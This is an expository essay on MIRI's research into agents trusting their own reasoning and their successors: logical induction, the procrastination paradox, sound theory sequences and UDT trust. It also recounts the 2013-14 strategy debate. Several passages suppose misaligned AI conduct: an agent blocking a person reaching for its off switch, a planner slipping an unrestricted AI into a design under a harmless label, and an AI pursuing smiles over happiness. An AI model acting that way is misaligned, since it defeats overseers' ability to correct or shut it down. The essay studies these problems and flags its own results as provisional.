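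The July theorem still applies. Sawin and Demski's report showed that no computable method can give probability 1 to all true Π1 statements in the limit while also being weakly coherent and never dogmatic, meaning it never gives an undecided sentence probability 0 or 1. Garrabrant and colleagues gave up the first of these properties, so if Goldbach's conjecture is true but unprovable, a logical inductor's probability for it stays below 1 forever.

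### Beliefs about its own beliefs

Because a program computes the prices, PA can express statements about them. For each day n, there is a market version of the sentence about Alice's promotion, which is true exactly if its own price on day n is below 50 cents. A trader who bought below 50 cents and sold at 50 cents or more would always win.

Continuity rules out that trader because permitted traders must change gradually from buying to selling and cannot react to very small differences. Traders can still profit from prices that stay clearly away from 50 cents, so prices approach 50 cents over time. The November construction gave the same answer, but now a program can calculate it.

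Logical inductors also learn to estimate their own current probabilities, up to small errors. If PA is consistent, then for every n it can prove "PA has no proof of a contradiction with at most n characters" by checking all the proofs up to that length. These sentences are easy to list, so a logical inductor learns to assign the nth one a probability near 1 by day n. But it never becomes certain that PA is consistent with no limit on proof length, because PA cannot prove that statement.

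The property the institute most wanted was self-trust. If the inductor revises today's probabilities on the assumption that it will give φ a probability above 0.8 on some later day, its revised probability for φ is at least about 0.8. In *Logical Induction*, this approximate trust replaces the reflection principle that Löb's theorem rules out for a reasoner relying on proof. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017), a short version for a wider audience, lists it among the main results. However, self-trust holds only in the long run, and an agent that has to approve a successor today needs to know how large the error is now.

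### Cost and criticism

Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "ultimately impractical". It must simulate an ever-growing collection of traders and search for prices that satisfy them all, so it needs far more computing power than any trader it resists. The theorems give no useful limit on how long learning takes, so an inductor could have absurd probabilities for the first billion days and still pass the test. It also has no method for choosing which questions to work on, so nobody can direct it to the one question on which a decision depends.

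That last limitation troubled the philosopher David Corfield, who commented on Yuan's account. He wanted to understand why mathematicians come to believe a particular conjecture, often because it resembles something already proved. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen replied that an inductor does pick up some analogies. If two series of hard statements are easy to list and their truth values usually agree, their prices move together. The mathematician Mike Shulman doubted that many real analogies take this form. Yuan answered that the theory describes how an ideal reasoner with limited computing power should think, and that how people do think is a separate question. This is a fair defence of the theory, but it doesn't answer Corfield's question.

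### Later work

Researchers have also returned to random sampling. With earlier methods, someone who chose the order in which proofs arrived could push a reasoner's probability for an undecided sentence as high or as low as they liked. *An Untrollable Mathematician* describes a prior that prevents this by keeping each undecided sentence's probability between fixed limits. The limits hold because the sampling process could always draw that sentence, or its negation, next.

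The philosopher of science Hilary Putnam wanted to assign probabilities to the sentences of a language rich enough to express scientific theories, and wanted those probabilities to be accessible, ideally computable. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel, 2026) gives related impossibility results. If all arithmetical truths must have probability 1, no formula of arithmetic can define the probabilities. If only provable sentences must have probability 1, a formula can define them but no program can compute them. Logical induction is compatible with this, because a program computes each day's prices but not the limit they approach.

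*Math for AI safety* (2026), an invitation to mathematicians, presents logical induction as one answer to the uncertainty that FairBot's all-or-nothing test leaves out. Anson Berns and a collaborator put logical induction to more direct use in 2026, when they started to model trust between logical inductors. One inductor represents human scientific and philosophical progress, and another represents an AI that improves over time. They ask under what conditions people would be justified in deferring to the AI's judgement, which is close to the question the institute asked about successors in 2013.

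These results are provisional. Most of the mathematics came from Claude Opus 4.8, an AI model made by Anthropic, which also checked proofs in Lean, a language for machine-verified mathematics. Claude's collaborator several times found large gaps between a claimed result and what Lean had verified, and released the notes before reading the formal proofs or even the formal statements of the theorems. The mathematical model also leaves out self-fulfilling predictions, and its agents take both boxes in Newcomb's Problem.

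## November and December 2013: how far an agent can trust its own reasoning

The tiling paper of June 2013 contained two constructions in which agents approve successors forever, the infinite waterfall and parametric polymorphism. At the next workshops, participants asked what such agents would do. The November workshop in Oxford included agents that reason about themselves as a topic, and five of the seven notes that MIRI lists from the December workshop are about self-trust. Fallenstein wrote two of them, Yudkowsky and Nisan Stiennon wrote one each, and Soares wrote up another of Fallenstein's constructions as *Fallenstein's Monster*. The most striking result was that the agents in a waterfall can all fail to act because each trusts its successors to do so.

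### The procrastination paradox

Suppose that a line of agents has the goal of getting a button pressed, and it does not matter who presses it or when. Agent 0 can press it today, agent 1 tomorrow, and so on without end. Agent n uses the theory Tₙ from a waterfall, so Tₙ proves that whatever Tₙ₊₁ proves is true. Each agent follows a rule that sounds sensible:

**Press the button unless your theory proves that a later agent will press it.**

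Agent 0 can now reason in T₀ as follows:

1. Tomorrow, agent 1 will either press the button or leave it alone.
2. If agent 1 presses it, then a later agent than agent 0 presses it.
3. If agent 1 leaves it alone, then by the rule T₁ proves that some agent after agent 1 will press it. Whatever T₁ proves is true, so again a later agent presses it.
4. So a later agent will press the button.

Agent 0 has a proof that somebody will press the button, so it leaves the button alone. The next day agent 1 finds the same proof in T₁, relying on T₂, and also leaves it alone. Every later agent does the same, so nobody ever presses the button.

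The general result came from Herreshoff, Fallenstein and Armstrong. As Yudkowsky states it in *The Procrastination Paradox*, if each theory in an infinite series extends PA and proves the next one sound, then all of them have only non-standard models. In the button example, T₀ proves that some later agent presses the button, but no agent presses it after any ordinary number of days. So T₀ can be true only in a model with extra, non-standard numbers, and the day of the pressing would have to be one of those.

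Yudkowsky and Herreshoff already knew that their waterfall proves the false statement that set theory is inconsistent. The theorem shows that no cleverer condition on each step would remove this problem. A reader noticed that the proof assumes arithmetic can define the series of theories, since the agents' rule refers to that series. This is a gap in the theorem as stated, but it hardly matters for machines, because an agent has to be able to write down the theory it gives its successor.

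Fallenstein's *Naturalistic trust among AIs* (2013) describes the same failure running backwards in time. The post comments on Weaver's idea about how AIs might trust one another's proofs. In its parable, a mathematician claims that infinitely many people have proved a theorem. Her own proof relies on her thesis advisor having proved it, the advisor's proof relies on an earlier advisor's, and so on, so nobody has proved the theorem without relying on an earlier proof. Fallenstein points out that Löb's theorem, which stops an agent from trusting an equal, also prevents this in a sound system like PA. The mathematician may accept her advisor's result only if the advisor used a weaker system, and a series of ever weaker systems comes to an end.

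### Why probabilities do not remove the paradox

Christiano's function P, from November 2012, satisfies a reflection principle that Löb's theorem does not rule out, but agents that rely on P can still procrastinate. Let Q(n) be the sentence "some agent after agent n presses the button", and let agent n press the button unless P(Q(n)) = 1. Suppose that P(Q(n)) < 1 for some n.

- If a later agent m also had P(Q(m)) below 1, the reflection principle would make P certain of that fact, and so certain that agent m presses the button. Then P(Q(n)) would be 1 after all. So P(Q(m)) = 1 for every later agent m.
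- In particular, P(Q(n + 1)) = 1. But if some agent after agent n + 1 presses the button, then some agent after agent n does. So P(Q(n)) = 1, which contradicts the supposition.

Hence P gives every Q(n) probability 1, and again nobody presses.

One response is to restrict the agents' goals. Fallenstein suggested requiring the value of an outcome to depend *continuously* on the agents' actions, so that very late events make very little difference. For example, suppose pressing the button on day n is worth 0.9ⁿ. Pressing it today is worth 1 and pressing it later is worth at most 0.9, so agent 0 presses it. An agent that expects each successor to fail with some small probability has a similar reason not to wait.

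This works for buttons, but some goals are not continuous. If the goal of having a good civilisation last forever were continuous, a civilisation that lasted long enough before dying out would be almost as good as one that never died out. Many people would not accept that, however long the civilisation lasted.

### A sequence of sound theories

The other response is to have each theory prove less about the next. In work with Christiano, Fallenstein, in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent*, keeps the form of the waterfall but replaces soundness with consistency. Let ψ(n) be "n is not the code of a proof of a contradiction in ZFC". Then Tₙ is PA with a single extra axiom:

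**If ψ(n), then Tₙ₊₁ is consistent.**

If ZFC is consistent, PA can verify the condition for any particular n, as in the waterfall, so each Tₙ proves that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent.

The proof that the theories are consistent is carried out in ZFC and starts by assuming that ZFC is inconsistent. Then there is a smallest n for which ψ(n) fails. The extra axiom of Tₙ begins with a condition that PA can refute, so Tₙ proves only what PA proves. Tₙ₋₁ therefore amounts to PA plus the consistency of PA, Tₙ₋₂ adds the consistency of *that* theory, and so on back to T₀. ZFC proves all these theories consistent. So ZFC proves "if ZFC is inconsistent, T₀ is consistent", or equivalently, "if T₀ is inconsistent, ZFC is consistent".

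As with the waterfall, Gödel's second theorem completes the argument. If T₀ were inconsistent, ZFC would prove its own consistency, which it can't do if it is consistent. So if ZFC is consistent, T₀ is too. Each later theory is then consistent in turn, because if Tₙ₊₁ were inconsistent, Tₙ would prove both that Tₙ₊₁ is inconsistent and that it is consistent.

Soundness then follows easily, because Tₙ adds to PA only the claim that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent, and that claim is true. These theories are therefore true of the ordinary natural numbers, whereas the theories of the old waterfall cannot be.

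Consistency is enough to justify trust in Π1 statements, because a consistent theory that contains PA never proves a false one. For example, it never wrongly proves that a program will never give the poison. PA can prove this general fact, so an agent that knows that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent can trust every Π1 statement that Tₙ₊₁ proves. Fallenstein's example of a suitable goal is "do not destroy the world", which is suitable if a bounded calculation can determine whether the world still exists at a given time.

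The goal of getting the button pressed is not of this kind, so the paradox does not arise. In the third step of the argument, agent 0 cannot go from "T₁ proves that a later agent presses" to "a later agent presses". T₀ is also sound, so if agent 0 leaves the button alone because T₀ proves that a later agent will press it, then a later agent will. The button therefore gets pressed, either by agent 0 or by a later agent. The drawback is that agents with such goals may have to do the work themselves, because they can't always prove that a successor will.

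The theories still get weaker from one generation to the next. Tₙ proves everything that Tₙ₊₁ proves and also proves that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent, which Tₙ₊₁ cannot do. Fallenstein argues that the loss is mild. Logicians measure the strength of a theory by an infinite number called its *proof-theoretic ordinal*. The ordinal never rises from one generation to the next, and no sequence of ordinals can fall forever, so at some generation it must stop changing, and all later agents have equally strong theories by this measure. Fallenstein conjectured that the ordinal is the same as PA's from the start but had not had time to check.

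A reader objected that such a sequence can't be useful, because T₀ contains all the later theories and so nobody would have a reason to use T₁. Fallenstein replied that T₀ plus the statement that T₀ is consistent is stronger still, so by the same reasoning nobody should use T₀, PA, or any other sound theory. An agent gives its successor T₁ because it can approve a successor that uses T₁ but not one that uses T₀.

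### What logicians knew about such sequences

Logicians had already found sequences like Fallenstein's. *Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies* (Łełyk and Walsh, 2025) reports that Haim Gaifman asked whether there is a computable sequence of theories in which each proves the next consistent. Harvey Friedman, Craig Smoryński and Robert Solovay showed that there is, even when the theories are sound and extend PA. They also showed that PA can never prove that every theory in such a sequence proves the next consistent. Fallenstein observed the same limit in a footnote: the theory the agents share cannot verify the whole sequence, even though each agent can verify its own successor.

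The old waterfall also resembles a construction by Albert Visser, a sequence of consistent theories that each prove every instance of reflection for the next. In Łełyk and Walsh's version of his proof, each theory has the condition that no contradiction in ZF has turned up so far, which is nearly the same device as the one in the tiling paper. So much of what the workshops proved about sequences of theories was not new to logic, although the application to agents was.

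Łełyk and Walsh also describe results that show where trust becomes unsafe. In the table, R stands for any condition that a finite calculation can check.

| Each theory proves that the next is right whenever it proves a statement of the form | Can every theory in a computable sequence really be right about such statements? |
|---|---|
| for all n, R(n) | Yes |
| there is an n such that R(n) | Yes |
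| there is an x such that for all y, R(x, y) | No |
| any statement at all | No |

Fedor Pakhomov and Walsh had proved the "no" in the third row, and the button gives a quick way to see it. Agent m presses the button if no number is the code of a certain proof in its theory. "A later agent presses the button" therefore means that there is an agent m such that, for all y, y is not the code of that proof. This statement has the form in the third row, so the paradox doesn't need the full trust of the waterfall.

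The second row is more encouraging. Suppose that each agent searches for a proof only for a limited time. Running an agent then shows whether it presses the button, so "a later agent presses the button" moves up to the second row. In some sequences, every theory is right about such statements and proves that the next one is too. If an agent in such a sequence leaves the button to its successors because it has proved that one of them will press it, it is right to do so. Eventually an agent will fail to find the proof in time and will press the button.

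Łełyk and Walsh's own theorems are mainly about sequences too complicated for any program to list. For these, the answer depends on how the sequence is described in arithmetic. An agent that has to install a theory in a machine cannot use such sequences.

### Theories that refer to themselves

All these constructions define each theory in terms of the next, so the definitions never reach a starting point. The diagonal lemma still guarantees that at least one sequence of theories fits such a definition. Stiennon's *Recursively-defined logical theories are well-defined* gives a proof by Sawin and Fallenstein that there is only one, in the sense that any two sequences that fit the definition prove the same theorems.

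The proof uses Löb's theorem. Let U and V be two sequences of theories that fit, and let E be the statement that they are equivalent. Assume that PA proves E. Every theory in U contains PA, so it proves E too. Within that theory, "provable in U" can therefore be replaced by "provable in V" in each axiom, which turns the axioms into those of the matching theory in V. The same holds with U and V swapped, so the two sequences are equivalent. This argument can be formalized in PA, so PA proves "if PA proves E, then E". By Löb's theorem, PA proves E.

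This gives another short proof that the waterfall with no conditions attached is inconsistent. The sequence in which every theory is inconsistent fits the definition, because if Tₙ₊₁ proves everything, an axiom scheme that makes Tₙ accept whatever Tₙ₊₁ proves makes Tₙ accept everything too. By uniqueness, no other sequence fits. Stiennon derives Gödel's second incompleteness theorem and Löb's theorem in the same way, and remarks that the result may already have been in the literature.

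### What polymorphism loses

Parametric polymorphism avoids the procrastination paradox. Tκ proves only truths about the ordinary numbers, so if nobody presses the button, it never proves that a later agent will. The paradox's argument fails at the third step because Tκ cannot prove that κ is greater than 0.

Polymorphism has a different drawback, named in the title of Fallenstein's other note on self-trust, "Decreasing mathematical strength in one formalization of parametric polymorphism". The axiom from April shows how such a loss can arise. Tκ proves "if κ > 0, then Tκ is consistent". Suppose that a successor proves this and its parent relies on that proof instead of finding its own. The axiom replaces κ with κ − 1, so the parent learns only that Tκ is consistent if κ > 1. If the result passes through a chain of ten agents, the condition becomes κ > 10. All the agents have the same theory,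 but a conclusion that involves κ gets slightly weaker each time an agent relies on another's proof of it.

### Vingean reflection and the HOL proof assistant

The institute kept working on the problem under a broader name, *Vingean reflection*. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, the institute's technical research agenda by Soares and Fallenstein, lists it with realistic world-models, decision theory and logical uncertainty as the problems of designing highly reliable agents. The name comes from the tiling paper's Vingean principle, that an agent should be able to trust a smarter successor without predicting its particular actions. An overview paper on the subject followed in 2015.

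That year Fallenstein and the computer scientist Ramana Kumar also tried a form of the idea on real software. A proof assistant is a program that checks every step of a proof, and HOL, short for higher-order logic, is a popular family of them. Kumar and several colleagues had already described HOL inside one of these programs and proved there that whatever HOL proves is true in all models of HOL. This doesn't establish that HOL has a model, and if HOL is consistent, HOL can't prove that it has one.

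MIRI's announcement, *New paper*, explains what Fallenstein and Kumar added. They distinguished the "inner" HOL, which the program describes, from the "outer" HOL, which it uses to write the description. They showed how to interpret the inner system's terms so that they mean the same as the outer system's. When the inner system proves a statement of a certain kind, the outer system can then conclude that the statement is true. The missing model has to come from an extra axiom, and they found a simpler one that is enough. This let them implement *model polymorphism*, a later form of Fallenstein's idea from 2013.

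They did this because hardly anyone had modelled a verification system inside itself, and Fallenstein worried that theory alone would give researchers a poor sense of where the engineering difficulties lie. The worry was justified, because the worst difficulties came from a feature of HOL that lets one expression apply to many types of object, and nothing in the earlier theory had pointed to it. In replies to reviewers that Open Philanthropy published, MIRI added that an intern was working on a similar project in a programming language with a richer type system. But at the end of 2015 it reported that the basic tools for that project were still missing. Fallenstein and Kumar had so far built a logic that could partly verify itself, but no agent that acted on the results. Their next goal was to build toy agents in HOL that use model polymorphism.

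### Trust between agents that maximise expected utility

The work on HOL still concerned agents that act on proofs. In April 2013 Armstrong had pointed out that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning, but he did not show that any probabilistic agent would trust its successors. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches the first results of this kind for agents that follow updateless decision theory (UDT).

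They define one agent as trusting another if, given the chance to modify it, the first would not prefer to. A set of properties tiles if the agent at earlier times trusts itself at later times. The definition also covers trust between people and AIs. When people are deciding whether to trust an AI, the question is when they would be justified in leaving it as it is. Anson Berns and a collaborator also studied this question in 2026, using logical inductors. For an AI's trust in people, the question is whether it would let them shut it down or modify it.

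The results depend on which version of UDT the agent uses. UDT 1.1 chooses a whole policy at once, while UDT 1.0 chooses one action at a time, picking the response to its present observation that its original beliefs rate best. An agent using UDT 1.0 can fail to coordinate its own choices. Suppose it twice chooses between a red and a green button, and forgets its first choice before making the second. It gets $10 if it presses green both times, $5 if it presses red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it is 90 per cent sure that it pressed red the first time, red is worth $4.50 on average and green only $1. So it presses red, although pressing green both times would have paid twice as much as pressing red both times.

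For UDT 1.1, the result follows almost immediately if the world is fair, meaning that a policy's value depends only on the agent's outward behaviour. For any policy that includes self-modification, another produces the same behaviour without it, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying because a single calculation settles everything in advance, so no part of the agent has to trust another. This approach also violates the Vingean principle.

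Their main theorem is about UDT 1.0. Suppose that an agent in one situation can rewire itself so that it will take a particular action in a second situation. The proof shows that some ordinary action is at least as good:

1. Rewiring is worth exactly as much as pretending to rewire and then taking that action in the second situation anyway. (The paper assumes this as a finer form of fairness.)
2. This is worth no more than the best *pair* of actions, one for each situation, with no rewiring in the first.
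3. The agent expects to do at least as well if it takes the best action in the first situation and then, in the second, "whatever the best pair contains", without knowing which action that is.
4. The agent is certain that the best pair's action in the second situation is also the one that looks best there when considered alone. This excludes cases like the two buttons.
5. The agent is certain that it will take whatever action looks best there, because it knows its own decision rule. So it loses nothing by leaving the second situation to its later self.

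Another assumption is that each self-modification changes the response to only one other situation and cannot force another self-modification. The agent needs to know how it will decide later but not what it will do, as the Vingean principle requires.

The argument depends heavily on its assumptions, as Demski and colleagues admit. They single out the third step, which requires the agent to know exactly how good its action will be, or else overestimate it, even though it may not know which action it will take. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is, and call it almost a violation of the Vingean principle. The limit on self-modification is also severe, since replacing one's whole way of thinking changes far more than one response. The agent also needs probabilities about its own probabilities, which Christiano's construction can provide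 but no computer can calculate.

Even with better assumptions, a theorem of this form would only show that the agent is stable, meaning that it would choose to leave itself unchanged. The same would be true of an agent with a harmful goal.

Demski and colleagues hope to replace their idealised agent with one based on logical induction. The first difficulty is that UDT relies on its original beliefs, and a logical inductor's original beliefs can be absurd. They illustrate what they want with a variant of a standard puzzle, counterfactual mugging. Omega tosses a coin. On heads it asks the agent for $10, and on tails it pays the agent $100 if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. UDT pays because paying is the better policy as judged before the toss.

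In a variant, the coin has an unknown bias, which Omega first demonstrates with several tosses. If Omega predicts what the agent would do *after seeing those tosses*, a UDT agent uses them as evidence and pays only if it puts the chance of heads below 10/11. If Omega instead averages over all the demonstrations the agent might have seen, the agent ignores the tosses and pays. So a UDT agent learns from evidence whenever doing so is the better policy. Demski and colleagues want an agent that treats the results of its own calculations the same way, so that poor early beliefs do little harm.

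Demski and colleagues do not yet know how to build one. It isn't obvious what counts as an observation when an agent learns by thinking. They propose using the agent's entire belief state, but a sentence listing all of a logical inductor's current probabilities is much longer than any sentence it has assigned a probability so far. Sam Eisenstat has found a way to extend the probabilities to such long sentences. Demski and colleagues conjecture that, with some further conditions, this would support a more realistic theorem about trust, though they expect that theorem to be "still woefully unrealistic".

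## The dispute of 2013 and 2014 over whether these were the right problems

On 27 October 2013, between the September and November workshops, Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser met three people who doubted MIRI's strategy: Holden Karnofsky, then co-CEO of GiveWell; Jacob Steinhardt, a Stanford graduate student in computer science who had attended the April workshop; and Dario Amodei, a Stanford postdoctoral researcher in biophysics who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic.

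MIRI (2014) published a 62-page transcript the following January, with a summary of the disagreements. Steinhardt drafted the summary, and Yudkowsky rewrote the entries he thought misstated his views. MIRI edited the transcript and paraphrased parts of it.

### What the Löbian obstacle was for

Steinhardt did not think AI researchers generally regarded reflection, a system's reasoning about itself, as an important problem. Yudkowsky argued that it was important because a system that makes a mistake in rewriting its own code can permanently change what it is trying to do, whereas learning a new fact leaves its algorithms the same. Steinhardt considered this one of several useful ways to look at AI, and possibly not the best.

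Late in the meeting, the two discovered that they had been arguing about different claims. Yudkowsky said that he had never considered the Löbian obstacle a big obstacle to AI. He valued it because it was precise enough for other people to work on and gave them a way into the study of reflection. He said the eventual theory of AI might avoid it, or somebody might find a very simple solution. Steinhardt had heard this several times, but had taken it to mean that the obstacle was small, not that it might be no obstacle at all. He admitted that he had only skimmed the tiling paper.

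Yudkowsky thought the obstacle would probably turn out to be irrelevant. He said it would be "kind of sad but still plausible" if the work on it had taught nobody anything about reflection. He thought it much less likely that self-modification was the wrong way to approach AI.

This makes the choice of problem easier to defend, because critics can't refute it by showing that real systems will never meet the obstacle. It also makes the results harder to judge, because MIRI can then count a way around the obstacle as progress on safety only if researchers also learn something from it about reflection in general.

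### Mathematicians, academics and the missing field

Steinhardt also questioned whether mathematicians had the best skills for the work. Karnofsky wanted MIRI to spend more time with Steinhardt's colleagues in AI and less with whichever academics happened to pay attention. He thought the problem was far too hard for a small team that Yudkowsky had trained, and that it needed a large academic field like string theory. The criticism puzzled Muehlhauser, who saw engaging academics as a large part of his daily work. Yudkowsky said he would be more enthusiastic about an open field if he could picture how the world might go, in five years, from nobody knowing how to build any AI that powerful to everyone knowing how to build a Friendly one.

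Yudkowsky also doubted that academics would do the work well. He said that any computer security expert would ask how a design could fail, but people kept proposing designs for Friendly AI without asking this. Amodei found this argument circular, because all of Yudkowsky's examples came from Friendly AI, and the value of that field was part of the debate. Karnofsky thought academics mainly lacked "cause neutrality", the willingness to choose a problem by how much it matters. If something else drew good academics to the subject, he expected them to criticise their own ideas as they did elsewhere. He conceded that neither side's view could be tested.

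They also disagreed about how to hand problems over to academics. Steinhardt and Amodei thought a description in plain English would be enough, because academics are trained to make problems precise once they understand them. Yudkowsky expected MIRI would have to do 50 to 80 per cent of the work first. He estimated that stating the Löbian obstacle was about half of the work on it. If he was right, MIRI's choice of problems depended heavily on which ones he had managed to state.

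### Whether safety has to come first

According to Steinhardt, designers who build in safety from the start need the least technical research, but someone has to persuade them to do so. The more safety research there is, the later in a project they can add safety.

Amodei imagined Google building a vision system about as good as the human visual cortex, using statistical learning that nobody understood in detail. He asked whether it would be unsafe to put this system inside a Friendly AI. Yudkowsky's answer was less strict than his critics expected. He was fairly relaxed about parts that only supply information, provided that the learning algorithm was well understood. He worried about parts that choose actions, and most of all about parts that rewrite the system. He argued that a design made for safety leaves many places where almost any method will do, but he doubted that anyone could build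 a powerful system without such a design and make it safe afterward.

Karnofsky thought researchers should wait for better tools. He considered Friendly AI so hard that they had basically no chance of solving it without more advanced AI. He had in mind a planner that would work like Google Maps. It would propose steps and predict their results, and a person would decide whether to follow them. It would also let researchers test their ideas on an actual AI, which they could not do with pure theory.

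Yudkowsky replied that AI might develop too fast for this, and that people would end up following plans they did not understand. In his example, someone asks the planner for a machine to cure malaria. The design includes a small, unrestricted AI under a harmless-sounding label such as "malaria cure efficiency enhancer". Nothing in the planner's explanation is false, but it is too long to follow. Amodei thought a printout of the expected consequences would reveal the danger, since the world with the extra AI would soon look very different from the world without it. Yudkowsky granted that any one danger might have a remedy. But he expected a capable planner to keep finding new harmful ways to reach its goal, so designers who blocked them one at a time would never finish.

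Steinhardt and Amodei found a system that only answers questions plausible. Yudkowsky thought a system with no goals might be possible, but would take fifty years longer to develop than a Friendly AI. He expected people and AIs to build advanced AI together, and did not see how a system without goals could help with the design. The others pointed out that compilers and proof assistants already help programmers.

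Amodei concluded that much of this depended on transparency, meaning how easily people can see what a system is doing and why. Yudkowsky agreed that if Friendly AI proved much easier than he expected, transparency would be the reason. He was pessimistic because AI researchers usually look for methods that work and only later try to understand them. He also thought that neural networks had "lost" to better-understood methods, but Steinhardt corrected him, saying they were "the hottest thing around".

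### Statistical guarantees or proofs

Everyone at the meeting agreed that a general AI is much harder to predict than a Mars rover. Amodei asked whether designers should respond by trying harder for proofs or by relying more on statistics. Steinhardt favoured statistics, which he thought could give robust results without strong assumptions. He doubted that logical methods would scale to human-level AI.

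Yudkowsky wanted to prove things about the system's reasoning, for example that it approximates Bayes' rule and that no self-modification adds a new, independent risk of error. He did not want to prove theorems about the outside world, which first-order logic describes badly, and the system's beliefs about the world would still be probabilistic. This is a more modest use of proof than the one Steinhardt was criticizing, although the agents in the tiling paper do prove theorems about their surroundings.

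He objected to testing because the conditions change. After a thousand good draws from a barrel, one can trust the next draw from the same barrel. But a system that becomes far more intelligent than people gains options it never had in testing. In his example, an AI wants people to smile, and at first it can only achieve this by making them happy, which it does thousands of times. Once it can produce smiling faces directly, it fills the world with them.

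Steinhardt and Amodei thought this AI was too badly designed to become dangerous. It would need a detailed understanding of people to make them smile in ordinary life, and a system that coped so poorly with change would break down long before it became powerful. Yudkowsky replied that the AI fully understood the difference between smiles and happiness, but the programmers had misunderstood which of the two it was pursuing. A false belief leads to failed predictions, which the rest of the system can detect, but nothing similar corrects a wrong goal, so working well is necessary for safety but not sufficient.

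Steinhardt accepted that getting an AI to work out what it should value was a real problem, but he expected commercial demand to lead to progress. Researchers already had programs that inferred a driver's preferences among smooth, bumpy and slippery roads from how the person drove. Yudkowsky was unimpressed, because the programmers had supplied those categories. He thought an AI would learn by itself only the categories that improve its predictions. He did not expect prediction to settle questions about values, such as whether a patient with severe brain damage is still a person.

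Steinhardt answered that an AI that predicts human behaviour would probably form a concept of what people really want, as one of perhaps a thousand concepts. He agreed that nothing would make the AI act on it. Both men thus thought somebody would have to connect the right concept to the AI's actions, but they disagreed about whether the AI would have that concept.

Yudkowsky expected the rule for working out values to be about 10 per cent of the work, and the other 90 per cent to be building the rest of the AI so that the rule would survive self-improvement. This helps explain why MIRI was studying self-trust while its critics wanted it to study values.

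### Whether undecidability matters in practice

Steinhardt argued further against the Löbian obstacle in the comments on Muehlhauser's LessWrong post *The inefficiency of theoretical discovery*. Muehlhauser had argued in the post that important ideas often go undeveloped for decades, so people who care about a neglected question may make progress on it easily. One of his examples was Christiano's probabilistic logic, which appeared only in 2013 although its ingredients had existed since at least the 1940s.

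In Steinhardt's own experience, by contrast, someone had already explored nearly every promising idea he had. One of his papers on verifying systems that involve chance had required three uncommon tools, and another researcher had come close to the same result but probably lacked the third. He thought that MIRI found new results easily because it worked on questions nobody else was asking. He compared its theory of modal agents to his high-school hobby of inventing mathematical objects and studying their properties. The comparison is too harsh, because economists had studied games between programs that read each other's code long before MIRI did, although modal agents themselves were new.

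He had two arguments against the obstacle:

- People predict their own future behaviour reasonably well in spite of Löb's theorem, and he had seen no argument for why AIs should be different.
- Computer scientists routinely prove facts about programs, although in theory such questions are undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can answer them for every program. In practice the undecidable cases rarely get in the way.

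A reader who worked on program analysis objected that these cases get in the way all the time. Researchers cope by working only with kinds of program where the difficulty can't arise. The objection corrects Steinhardt's description of the field but partly supports his conclusion, because an AI could also restrict itself to successors that are easy to analyse.

Fallenstein's better reply was that the Löbian obstacle has nothing to do with undecidability. Steinhardt had suggested that an AI could require a proof of safety for every proposed change. Some safe changes would have no proof, but he thought the AI could do without them. Fallenstein answered that MIRI's work started from this same proposal. The problem arises when the successor will follow the same policy, as in the tiling paper. Nobody can examine the millionth AI in such a line in advance, so the designers have to argue in general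 terms that each AI accepts only proven changes and therefore builds only safe successors. The first AI needs to make the same argument, but Löb's theorem prevents it from doing so.

Fallenstein was right about the logic, but this doesn't answer the argument about people. To answer that, Fallenstein imagined a computer emulation of Steinhardt's brain that tries to become superintelligent through billions of small changes to itself. Fallenstein expected the emulation either to lose its values or to refuse most of the changes because it could not be sure enough of them. As far as Fallenstein knew, only formal proofs could give the necessary confidence. Steinhardt thought there was probably a more human-like kind of reasoning that would be safe enough, but neither of them could describe a working example.

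Christiano took a position between them. He agreed that Muehlhauser had overstated the importance of his result and called modal agents a toy problem. But he pointed out that nobody had a formal account of a reasoner that thinks "my decisions are good because my beliefs correspond to reality". If people can reason like this, that is a reason to look for such an account, and the gap in understanding is no smaller.

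Steinhardt's main complaint was that MIRI did not test its ideas against concrete cases. Fallenstein could offer only toy models, arguing that nobody could write down a real self-improving AI. Fallenstein also conceded that the July workshop had run into trouble because participants did not know Haim Gaifman's work on logical uncertainty well enough, and called this an avoidable failure. In comments that Open Philanthropy published, MIRI later defended its use of logic as the simplest formal setting for studying reasoners that can't deduce everything.

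### Which problems the critics preferred

At the October meeting, Steinhardt was "much more excited" about a different question, which he had heard from Christiano. The question was how an AI with unlimited computing power could acquire the goals it is supposed to adopt if it does not know what they are. Yudkowsky did not reject the question, but said he had nothing else as precise as the Löbian obstacle.

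He then proposed the problem of designing an AI agent that pursues a goal but has no incentive to remove its own off switch. In the transcript on Open Philanthropy's website, the two try to make the problem precise.

1. Steinhardt first suggested a program that regularly reads an input and stops if the input is 1. Yudkowsky objected that this was a property of the machine and not of the agent's reasoning. An agent that wants to build a tall stack of blocks will build less if someone switches it off, so it would move to a machine without the switch.
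2. Steinhardt then suggested an agent that gets the best result it can, on condition that it always shuts down when a certain light comes on. The agent now keeps the switch. But if it sees a person reaching for the button, it will put a hand in the way, because then the light never comes on and the condition is never broken.

Steinhardt agreed that his second agent would do this. He thought the full problem depended on too many other problems to be the right one to work on yet. Still, the exchange quickly produced a precise difficulty that did not involve Löb's theorem, which is some evidence that MIRI had more problems to choose from than Yudkowsky thought.

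Muehlhauser and Steinhardt talked again on 21 January 2014, and MIRI (2014) published a paraphrase of the conversation. Steinhardt recommended starting from the ordinary problem of software errors in autonomous systems and working up gradually to more complex systems. Computer scientists were already fairly good at proving that a program meets a formal requirement. The hard part was writing a requirement that matches what people want, and few people worked on that. He also wanted more flexible methods of verification, which might combine logic with probability, and better tools for understanding what a system has learned.

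Muehlhauser had once drafted a similar case under the title "Trustworthy autonomous programs". He warned that a self-improving, human-level AI would differ from a self-driving car because engineers could not simply test it, switch it off and try again. But he was fairly optimistic about program synthesis, the automatic construction of programs that meet a specification. He imagined an AI with a small, formally verified decision-making core surrounded by larger, unverified parts. He based this idea on seL4, the verified core of an operating system.

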